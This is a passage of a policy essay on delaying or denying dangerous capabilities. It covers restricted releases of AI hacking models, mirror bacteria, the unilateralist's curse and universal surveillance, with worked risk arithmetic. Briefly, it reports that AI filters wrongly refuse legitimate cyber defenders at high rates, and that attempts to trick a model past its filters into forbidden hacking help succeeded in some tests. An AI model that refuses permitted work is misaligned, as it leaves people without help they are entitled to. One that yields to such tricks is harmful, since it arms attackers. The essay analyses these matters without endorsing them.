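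Companies with paid staff did much better on their own code. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a product based on a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The delay gave paid teams enough time to repair their own software, but it was too short for much of the volunteer-maintained software that many of the same companies depend on.

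### What has to happen before the buffer ends

A flaw stops being useful to attackers only after defenders have found it, repaired it and installed the repair. As a rough calculation:

**share of openings closed = share found × share repaired × share installed**

Suppose defenders find 80 per cent of the flaws that attackers would later find, maintainers repair 12 per cent of those, and 91 per cent of the affected systems install the repairs. The delay has then closed about 9 per cent of the openings. Installing the repairs on every system would raise this only to about 10 per cent, but repairing 60 per cent of the flaws found would raise it to about 44 per cent. In this example, money for maintainers would help far more than a better model for finding flaws.

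How much safety the delay adds depends on the attack. If any one of five flaws would let an attacker in, and there is a 44 per cent chance that defenders have repaired each one, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one is still open. But many attacks need several flaws in a row, so one repair can stop them. If an attacker needs three particular flaws, the chance that all three are still open is about 18 per cent. Other precautions, such as asking for a second proof of identity at login and keeping records that reveal an intruder, help in both cases.

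The calculation also assumes that attackers would find the same flaws as defenders. If software contains a nearly endless supply of flaws, repairing a few thousand will barely hinder attackers. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had already repaired before Anthropic reported them, so different searchers do find some of the same ones. But Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had in an earlier version of Firefox with the previous model. The next model may therefore find flaws that the current one misses, and it usually arrives within months.

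### How the delay can fail

A few members of a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the first day of its restricted release, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They reportedly used it regularly, though not for hacking. Anthropic told PYMNTS that it had no evidence of the problem spreading beyond an outside supplier's systems (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*). A company can cut off this kind of access once it notices it.

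Leaks become more likely as more organizations join. If each has a 1 per cent chance a year of letting in an unauthorized user, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39 per cent with 50 organizations and 87 per cent with 200. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations and people will eventually need such tools, and no plausible vetting could prevent all leaks from a group that large.

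Keeping the group with access small leaves most defenders out. A repair by Microsoft or Apple still protects customers who have never heard of Glasswing, but it doesn't help a hospital with software that nobody else uses, or a company whose government is on bad terms with the developer's. Access can also depend on politics. The American government once ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 under export controls, and the company later restored it for some American organizations.

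Repairs can help attackers, since anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what was wrong. AI makes that comparison faster. Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a repair comes out before it publishes the details, close to Verizon's median of 43 days for installing one. If the two periods start together, nearly half of the repairs could still be incomplete when the details appear. A longer wait would protect slow organizations, but it would also keep useful information from other defenders.

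Some systems are never repaired, so extending the delay from seven months to seven years would not protect them. The security company Qualys gave Verizon over a billion records on flaws that attackers already use. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Qualys analyst Saeed Abbasi (2026) reports that 35 per cent of the affected installations were still unrepaired after 28 days, and about 9 per cent, or 47 million, had no prospect of repair soon. Organizations repaired more installations than in any earlier year, but the number needing repair had grown almost eightfold in four years. Abbasi concludes that only automatic repair can keep up. Qualys sells automatic repair, so his remedy deserves more suspicion than his figures.

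### Holding back a feature instead of a model

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a first for an OpenAI model. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

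It then released Astra to paying customers but limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers, with a wider group of approved defenders to follow. Ordinary users got the rest of the model's abilities straight away, unlike with Mythos Preview. But the protection depends on filters. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. Other safeguards should catch some of what gets through, but a reliable way past all of them would let anyone with an account use the advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic accepts the same risk with its Fable models.

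Filters also block defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI responded in August with a more permissive version of its previous model for people it had vetted. It also has a commercial reason to grant access freely, since Fortune (2026) reports that it sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of income. A company that both sells access and decides who is safe enough to have it needs an outsider to check its decisions.

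### How much a cyberattack can destroy

Most cyberattacks do limited damage, so this case only partly tests the argument about one person. Anthropic says the worldwide cost of cybercrime is hard to estimate but might be around $500 billion a year. Society absorbs that loss every year, so Glasswing doesn't have to be nearly perfect to be worthwhile. Its $100 million of free use would pay for itself if it reduced one year's cost of cybercrime by one part in 5,000, not counting volunteers' unpaid work.

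The argument applies more directly to software that a very large number of organizations use. One flaw in it could give one attacker access to hospitals, banks and power companies at once. Even then, people might die in the meantime, but these organizations could usually disconnect the affected machines and restore their data, whereas the deaths in a pandemic can't be undone.

### Lasting denial or resilience

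Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep dangerous AI capability away from rogue actors indefinitely. Toner summarizes their plan as tracking advanced chips, guarding the parameters of dangerous models and building in safeguards. She agrees with much of their reasoning, including that enough bad actors exist to make attacks likely and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she thinks trying to deny them access permanently would fail and would damage people's freedom.

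Her reason, which also weakens chip controls, is that a capability that takes a world-class computing centre today may run on a good gaming laptop in a couple of years. She asks us to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan also think that denying people a capability for long would require intrusive control, and like her they favour resilience.

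Critics of this view answer that some harms leave no time to adapt. A company can install a software repair in weeks, but a new virus could spread around the world before anyone had made enough vaccine. If the first attack might kill millions of people, we can't wait to learn from it. Toner concedes much of this, saying that the buffer may be too short and that she doesn't like our chances if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together.

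The critics show that lasting limits on access would be valuable, but not that anyone could maintain them. A delay of four to seven months is of little use against a threat that takes ten years to prepare for, and all of Toner's objections would apply again to a ten-year delay. Glasswing also poses a problem for her side, because most of the known open-source flaws were still unfixed after nearly seven months, even though software is about the easiest thing to repair quickly and its makers had help from the model they feared. For anything slower to repair than software, preparation would have to begin well before the dangerous capability exists, so forecasting is at least as important as holding models back.

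The two sides' practical proposals are closer than their slogans. Toner reports that many supporters of denial, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt, and she favours short delays herself. Her suggestions for biology also include screening DNA orders, which is a form of denial.

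## Mirror bacteria: agreeing not to build something

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria would do damage nobody could repair, however much warning people had. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium or yet knows how to. Several of the scientists had hoped to make one someday, but they now asked that no one do so. They were proposing relinquishment, and the circumstances are about as favourable to it as they are ever likely to be.

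### Cells built the other way round

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost only one form of each. Its proteins are made of "left-handed" building blocks and its DNA of "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of each of these molecules. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) says that by itself it would work just like an ordinary bacterium. Evolution can't produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once.

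Problems arise when a mirror organism meets ordinary ones, because living things recognize each other's molecules largely by shape. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an article by hosts of a conference in Singapore, gives the example of left-handed glucose, which we can taste but our bodies can't use. The body is also slow to break down mirror molecules, which makes some of them good medicines. One drug for dialysis patients consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids.

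### Why the scientists want nobody to make one

Bacteria get through the skin, the gut and the lungs all the time, and the immune system normally kills them. Adamala and colleagues fear that it would barely detect mirror bacteria, which could then multiply unchecked. In experiments, mirror proteins have often failed to provoke antibodies. A germ that the immune system can't detect would need no special adaptation to its host, so the same germ might infect people, animals and plants.

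Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many creatures that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would find less to eat, but they could still use some nutrients that have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues can't rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

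They don't think a safe version is possible either. Scientists could make the bacterium depend on a substance that doesn't occur in nature, but evolution or a mistake might defeat that safeguard, and even high-security laboratories have accidents. Someone else could also repeat the work without the safeguard. Few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). New ones might protect some people, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal, so resilience is very weak here.

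### How sure anyone can be

All of this is extrapolation, because nobody can observe a mirror bacterium infecting anything without first making one. Experts have also changed their minds. The geneticist George Church, one of the paper's authors, said at first in a 2010 interview that mirror germs could not infect us, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*. Most of his co-authors also began as sceptics. Their change of mind carries some weight because several of them were arguing against their own ambitions.

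*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that computer simulations suggest few antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but that researchers are less certain the immune system would miss them. Some of the sugars the immune system uses to recognise invaders already vary in handedness between species. According to the Russian-language news site KZ24, British scientific advisers have pointed out that mirror molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Some speakers at a workshop of the American National Academies thought that natural barriers might stop anyone from making a mirror organism that reproduces, and that it was too early to choose measures against one.

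Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants laboratories to test how immune systems react to mirror molecules. These tests would be worth funding, and they don't require a mirror organism. A strong immune reaction would be reassuring, although it couldn't prove that a whole mirror bacterium was safe.

The case against making mirror bacteria doesn't depend on certainty that they would cause a catastrophe, because the benefits of making them are so small. They might serve as factories for mirror drugs, but chemists can make those drugs in other ways. NTI's *Risky Business* finds no practical benefit in mirror life. If making a mirror bacterium had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of eventually killing a tenth of humanity, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths, in exchange for a scientific achievement and perhaps some cheaper medicines.

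### From a request to a rule

Scientists have since discussed the warning at several conferences. Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris in June 2025, according to The Debrief. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes an American meeting with more than 125 participants, and the Singapore conference took place in September 2026. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference at Asilomar in California signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards to be in place well before anyone can make a mirror organism.

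In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that wanted to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European public funders supported related work. Ireland writes that researchers have since cut back or abandoned these projects, and that several American funders now refuse to support attempts to create mirror life. Britain's main research funder has gone less far, adding mirror biology to its list of subjects with a risk of misuse. The scientists who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

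The main binding rule is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, which bans federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Violators face the same loss of funding as under the American policy on DNA orders. A university that takes federal money must also report any privately funded work of this kind every year. But a laboratory with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and the policy states that stopping everyone in the country would take a new law. In September, Huxiu, a Chinese news site, carried a report that no government had yet passed a law against such research.

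So most of the restraint is voluntary, and most of the rest depends on who funds the work. This is adequate while the work needs large grants, but it would do little to stop a wealthy person who wanted to fund it privately.

### Where to draw the line

Hardly anyone defends research whose stated goal is a mirror organism, but people disagree about how much earlier research should stop. Participants in a British roundtable in January 2025, summarized in the UK government's *Mirror life* (2025), wanted a clear distinction between mirror components, such as single proteins, and anything that can reproduce itself. Adamala and colleagues would also put some components off limits, including a complete mirror genome. They want no new restrictions on useful mirror molecules or on most research into ordinary, non-mirror artificial cells.

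The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror ribosome would make mirror proteins. WHO says that some scientists think nobody should make one. Others want it because it would simplify drug manufacturing, and the work could be done without living cells. Fady opposes making mirror ribosomes but could accept them if nobody ever put one in a cell.

A late line hinders science very little, but a laboratory could stay within the rules until it was one step from the end and then finish quickly, perhaps in secret. With an earlier line, a cheat would need years of expensive work, and others would have a better chance of noticing. Adamala and colleagues similarly say that anyone who tries to build mirror bacteria should face several difficult, costly and slow steps. The early line therefore looks better, at least while chemists can supply the drugs without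 a mirror ribosome. Fady's compromise would rely on every laboratory that had such a ribosome keeping its promise.

It is easy to draw an early line in the wrong place, though. The American policy covers dangerous research on all kinds of germs, and Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said in the report on Huxiu that it could turn out too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 projects that officials had suspended under the earlier order concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The Singapore hosts suggest increasing scrutiny in stages as research gets closer to a living mirror cell, instead of relying on one line. This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide when a project has moved up a stage, and the researchers are often the first to know.

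### Should we give up whole technologies?

The best-known call for relinquishment is Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and huge installations, he wrote, but the new technologies might let small groups cause destruction with little more than knowledge. He concluded that we should limit our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent, since it helped bring about the 1972 treaty banning them.

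That precedent is less encouraging than Joy hoped. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors, and a state that suspected its rivals of cheating had a reason to cheat too.

Bostrom objects to relinquishment as a general policy. Stopping technological progress altogether would require stopping almost all inventive work everywhere, which nobody could enforce. He thinks that succeeding would be ruinous too, because people would lose all the benefits of future technology, including protection from other dangers. But he doesn't object to giving up particular technologies. Joy's proposal covered whole fields with enormous benefits, while Adamala and colleagues ask the world to give up only one organism and a few of its parts.

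Bostrom's alternative is differential technological development, in which governments and funders would slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. As with the adaptation buffer, a delay is enough if people use it well. For mirror bacteria, funders would pay for ways to detect them and for studies of how immune systems react to mirror molecules, but refuse to fund making the organism. Adamala and colleagues suggest that several countries do this kind of research openly.

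Delay would help less than usual, since countermeasures are expected to prevent only a fraction of the harm. Mirror bacteria might still be unsafe after a delay of 20 years. It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Cheaper chemical methods of making mirror molecules remove the commercial reason for wanting mirror bacteria, but they also make the bacteria easier to build.

### The most optimistic group decides

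Even if everyone who could make a mirror bacterium meant well, somebody might still make one, because people judge risks differently and nobody needs the others' permission. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In their model, several groups each estimate the net benefit of an action, with some random error, and any group whose estimate is positive acts. If the action is in fact harmful, it will still happen if just one group overestimates its benefit by enough, even when the average estimate is sound.

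If each of n groups has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to proceed, and they judge independently, then:

**chance that at least one proceeds = 1 − 0.95ⁿ**

With ten groups, this is 40 per cent. The last column of the table shows the result if no group acted until at least one other had independently reached the same conclusion.

| Groups able to act | At least one proceeds | If a second group has to agree |
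|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |

Requiring a second opinion is very effective among three groups and still useful among ten. Among fifty, a group that wants to proceed will probably find another that agrees, so the rule would have to require something like a majority. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that groups in this position share their evidence, defer to a common decision, or at least treat others' inaction as a reason for doubt. Without such an arrangement, each of the ten groups would have to cut its error rate from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent to bring the combined risk back down to 5 per cent.

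Real groups don't judge independently, since they read the same papers. If all ten would make the same mistake, the risk falls to 5 per cent, but a second opinion would not reduce it. Something like this may have happened before 2024, when most experts who thought about mirror life assumed it was harmless. The published warning has made that shared mistake less likely, which leaves the problem of a scientist who has read it and still disagrees.

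A scientist has defied this kind of restraint before. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create babies with edited genes until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it. A court sent him to prison, and other scientists generally continued to hold back. His breach affected three children, but a single breach with mirror bacteria could cause a catastrophe, and a prison sentence would come too late to prevent it.

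### When the remaining steps become easy

Restraint is fairly easy at present because nobody can make a mirror bacterium, few laboratories could come close, and there is little money in it. The first two reasons will weaken together. Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that the ability was at least ten years away, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled an artificial cell of ordinary handedness from non-living parts. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The cell wasn't fully alive, but it shows that the general ability to build cells is advancing whether or not anybody works on mirror ones. Amodei has argued that powerful AI could bring mirror bacteria considerably closer.

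The lack of profit in mirror bacteria may last longer, though that depends on prices. Somebody patented left-handed glucose as a calorie-free sweetener decades ago, but it cost too much to make and never reached the shops. If demand for mirror products grows and chemists can't make them cheaply, using mirror bacteria to make them will start to look attractive. Some people also have motives other than money. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarizes a RAND plan that lists people who reject the warnings, people who believe they could control the risks, and people who imagine that a mirror organism would make a controllable weapon.

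RAND therefore wants the United States to begin with China and the other scientific powers, and to rely on openness. Szilard hoped to keep his discovery quiet, but the materials and skills for making mirror bacteria are too widely spread for secrecy to work, and a secret programme would make rivals suspect the worst. The new American policy makes this advice harder to follow. It bans federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", which include China, according to the report on Huxiu. The policy doesn't forbid collaboration, but it removes the usual way of paying for it.

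*Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) describes a rare chance to stop a threat, mirror life, before it emerges. Nuclear controls began after the bomb existed, so they have had to limit its spread. RAND thinks nobody could contain mirror life that way, because knowledge of how to make and modify it could spread quickly once one organism existed. Prevention therefore depends on every group that could make one choosing not to, though for now that involves very few people.

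The number of people able to make a mirror bacterium matters most. BBC Science Focus reports the UN board's warning that further progress could lower the cost and complexity of the work and widen "the range of actors who might attempt" it. The unilateralist's curse would then no longer be the main worry. Discussion can correct a well-meaning scientist's mistake, but it can't correct the intentions of somebody who wants to end humanity, and he would take the warning as a reason to build one. If 100,000 people could make and release a mirror bacterium, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year, the chance of a release within ten years would be 63 per cent.

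An agreement among scientists would offer no protection at that stage. Adamala and colleagues also suggest monitoring purchases of the building blocks for mirror DNA. This would add access control to relinquishment, but with the same kinds of gaps as screening DNA orders. One advantage is that the market for these materials is presumably still small, so governments could require every supplier to check its customers while there are few suppliers to regulate and few honest customers to inconvenience. If mirror drugs succeed, the market will grow and this will get harder every year.

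## Universal surveillance: watching everyone to stop a few

If a catastrophe needs only household materials, checks on buyers are useless, and Bostrom thinks only very close monitoring of the whole population could protect civilization. He calls the system he imagines the "High-tech Panopticon", after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's 18th-century design for a prison where a guard could watch any inmate at any time.

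### How it would work

In Bostrom's scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. The tag sends encrypted sound and video to a network of computers, where AI identifies the wearer's activity, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them, which includes most buildings and cars. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways somebody could use such a system.

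Unlike punishment, the system doesn't depend on what the attacker fears, so police can still stop someone in the apocalyptic residual before he has finished. But according to Bostrom, its success depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from things people should be free to do. He finds it plausible that existing technology, if fully used, could deal with a considerable share of the dangers that individuals might pose. His own example of easy nukes would be among the hardest to stop, since putting together glass, metal and a battery could take only minutes and look like mending a lamp.

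### The price

Bostrom says the whole world could have this system for less than 1 per cent of world economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that would be $1.12 trillion a year, so the claim is true if annual world output is above $112 trillion.

When his paper came out in 2019, the world had about 7.7 billion people and an output of roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates. The system would have cost 1.2 per cent of that output, so by this measure he was slightly wrong. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, output was roughly $135 trillion and the share was 0.8 per cent. World output has since grown to around $120 trillion at market rates and well over $200 trillion at purchasing power parity, which lowers the shares to just under 1 per cent and about half a per cent. Market rates are probably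 better for estimating the cost of cameras and computers, which poor countries have to buy at world prices, while purchasing power parity is better for the officers' wages.

The average also doesn't show who would have to pay. In a country where the average income is $700 a year, $140 is a fifth of it, so rich countries would have to cover most of the bill in poor ones. Bostrom also only assumes the $140 figure to show what would follow from it, and doesn't estimate the system's actual cost. Even one low-quality video stream, at one megabit a second, produces about four terabytes per person a year, so the operators would probably have to delete most of the footage quickly.

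Bostrom thinks a system at that price could even save money, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. That is plausible if the system works. Telling plotters from everybody else is a bigger obstacle than the cost.

### False alarms

The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait a detector looks for. When it is very low, most alarms are false even if the detector is excellent. Suppose one person in a million is plotting a catastrophe, or 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. A detector that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would find 7,920 plotters and miss 80. It would also flag about 8 million innocent people, so about one flag in a thousand would be right.

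Nobody could lock up all those people on such evidence. It would increase the world's prison population, now about 11 million, by more than two-thirds. Bostrom thinks that after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The table shows how accurate the detector would have to be.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number flagged | Innocent people per plotter found |
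|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,100 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,010 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 101 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 10 |

To reach Bostrom's ratio, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in the example. If plotters were ten times rarer, the limit would be about one in 100,000.

These rates cover a person's whole time under observation, but a tag would check its wearer continuously. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people each day would flag about 31 per cent at least once in a year. To wrongly flag just one person in 10,000 over a year, it could make only one mistake in about 3.7 million person-days of monitoring.

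A second check would help a great deal. Suppose officers investigate every flag, clear 99 per cent of the innocent people and recognize 99 per cent of the plotters. That would leave about 7,840 plotters and 80,000 innocent people, or roughly ten innocent people for each plotter, a much better ratio than Bostrom's. But the number of missed plotters would double to about 160. The calculation also assumes that the officers' mistakes are independent of the detector's. In practice, someone whose hobby is wrongly flagged as bomb-making may look like a bomb-maker to the officer too.

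A detector that missed only 80 of 8,000 plotters would be extremely useful if each plotter could destroy only one city, but 80 is far too many if one attacker can destroy everything. Even if each of those 80 had only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be about 55 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of missing none of the 8,000, the detector could overlook only about one plotter in 800,000. Making it more sensitive would catch more plotters but also flag more innocent people.

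### What bulk telephone records achieved

Nobody has built anything like the Panopticon, but the American government has tried collecting one kind of data on nearly everyone. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA) began gathering telephone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what people said. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

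The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the government, then investigated with access to classified material. Its chairman summarized the results for Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014). Before searching the records, the agency needed a reasonable suspicion that a number had links to terrorism. Analysts could then look at every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and so on for three steps. If each number had been in contact with 100 others, with no overlap, one search would reach about a million numbers.

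The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years it had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Where the records were useful, they mostly gave investigators more leads on people they already suspected or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. A majority of the board recommended ending the programme, though two of the five members disagreed with parts of the report. Congress ended bulk collection in 2015.

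The result doesn't show that a more intrusive system would fail. Phone records contain much less than continuous video, and the analysts started from known suspects instead of searching the whole population for people nobody suspected. There may also have been few plots to find. But the government had a strong incentive to report any success, and years of records on almost everyone's calls gave it hardly anything that ordinary investigations didn't. A system that collected more data would still be of little use if nobody knew which patterns indicated an attack.

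### Do attackers give themselves away?

People who plan attacks alone often reveal their views or intentions to others. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist acts alone. They found no standard profile, but other people generally knew about the attacker's grievance, his extremist views or his intention to use violence. In 64 per cent of cases, family or friends knew that he intended to commit terrorism, and in 58 per cent somebody knew details of his preparations. The attacks were rarely impulsive, so there was often time to act on what people knew. RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, also found that lone-actor terrorists had often announced their intentions. About a third had visibly changed their behaviour, though this was much more common among religiously inspired attackers (50 per cent) than among right-wing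 ones (15 per cent).

The signs are less common among mass shooters. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) covers 170 people who carried out such shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Seventy-nine of them, or 46 per cent, told somebody that they meant to do harm, but only 35 specifically mentioned a shooting. Of the 79, 52 told somebody in person and only ten did so online. A system that monitored everything on the internet but no offline conversations would therefore have picked up such a warning from about 6 per cent of the attackers, though many of these shootings took place before most people were online.

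A freedom tag would also pick up the conversations, but along with them it would pick up threats from everyone who never acts on them. The 79 shooters who gave a warning average about one or two a year. If only one American in 10,000 made a violent threat in a given year, which is surely too low, that would be more than 30,000 people, of whom fewer than one in 20,000 would go on to commit a mass shooting.

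Personal traits don't identify plotters any better. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with a sample of 2,108 people from the general population. The terrorists were more likely to have a criminal record, a diagnosed mental disorder or military experience, and to be unemployed. But millions of harmless people fit each description. If one person in a million were a plotter, and a trait were four times as common among plotters as among other people, only about four in a million people with that trait would be plotters.

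Some attackers also try to hide their plans. Robert Bowers killed 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018. According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, an analysis of his online activity, he posted less in the week before the attack and revealed his intention only in a post about a minute beforehand. Someone planning to kill millions would have even more reason to keep quiet, so the studies of ordinary attackers probably overstate how often such a person would warn anyone.

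Those who do give a warning often seem to want help. Peterson and colleagues found that shooters who had told somebody of their plans were more likely to have been suicidal beforehand and to have had counselling, while a desire for fame made no clear difference. They caution that a bad response to such warnings will discourage people from giving them. The Germanwings co-pilot kept quiet for a similar reason. If every dark remark brought a police visit, many people would say nothing, including some whom a friend or a doctor could have helped.

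### Tumbler Ridge

In one recent case, detection worked but did not prevent the attack. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself, according to the German broadcaster DW. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were injured.

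OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI on 26 February that an automated system had flagged the account and staff had reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They didn't tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". According to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which relays a story in *The Wall Street Journal*, the conversations described violent scenarios.

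The decision seems to have been close. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites press reports that about a dozen employees looked at the account and that some wanted to call the police. Edelson is a law firm campaigning against OpenAI over the case, so its account should be treated with some caution, but OpenAI has also said that it considered reporting the account. The company contacted the police only after the shooting, as the police confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not alerting them. The premier of British Columbia called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

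O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its rule for reporting accounts. Staff used to look for credible and imminent planning. Now they also consider that someone may be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, the means and the timing with ChatGPT, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. She said the company would have reported the account under the new rule. She wrote that OpenAI had worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so that work may well have begun before the shooting, but she didn't mention any review of accounts that staff had banned under the old rule.

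After the police released the attacker's name, the company also learned that she had opened a second account, which its system for recognizing returning banned users had missed. O'Leary promised to improve that system, set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, and regularly review how sensitive the automated detection should be.

A strict rule made sense to limit false alarms. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and many write violent fiction, vent their anger or describe frightening thoughts. The company argued that reporting people too often could distress a young person if police arrived without warning. But the old rule required a level of openness probably found in fewer than half of the specific threats people make in daily life, and an attacker can easily leave out the date.

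The right threshold depends on what happens to the people above it. Bostrom's ratio of a hundred innocent people per plotter would be terrible if they were all sent to prison, but very good if a trained officer only talked to them. If OpenAI had 500 million users and reported one in 100,000 of them each year, the world's police would receive 5,000 reports a year, or about 14 a day. They could look into all of these, even if only a few concerned real attackers. Nobody can say whether a report in June would have prevented the shooting eight months later, but it would have given the police a chance to learn things OpenAI couldn't see.

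### The dangers of the watchers

Universal surveillance would have a gap if even one country refused to adopt it, because somebody planning an attack could move there. Bostrom compares a country that refuses, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if the country is otherwise well run. Other countries would have to persuade or force it to comply, which would take something close to a world government, or one superpower strong enough to impose its will. A war to force surveillance on an unwilling country could itself cause a catastrophe.

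The people running the system are a risk too. Suppose about 195 governments each operate their part of it, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of turning it against its own citizens. The chance that at least one does so is about 18 per cent in a year and 86 per cent in a decade. The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, and some governments would be much more dangerous than that from the first day. An individual officer who was a plotter, or sympathized with one, could also ignore an alarm, and the insider problem that the anthrax letters raised would apply to every monitoring station. Bostrom suggests that the software could send anonymized footage to 100 randomly chosen citizens and involve the authorities only if at least ten of them thought it worth investigating. This would make abuse harder for a single officer, but not for a government that controlled the software.

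Surveillance also changes how innocent people behave, even if nobody abuses it. The American oversight board saw no sign that the NSA was misusing its telephone records to harass anyone. It still expected the programme to make it harder for journalists to talk to sources and for campaigners to talk to their members. Bostrom thinks people who feel that everything they do is recorded may become cautious and conventional. This could make the world less safe. Bostrom wants governments to support whistleblowers, who need to be able to talk to somebody in private.

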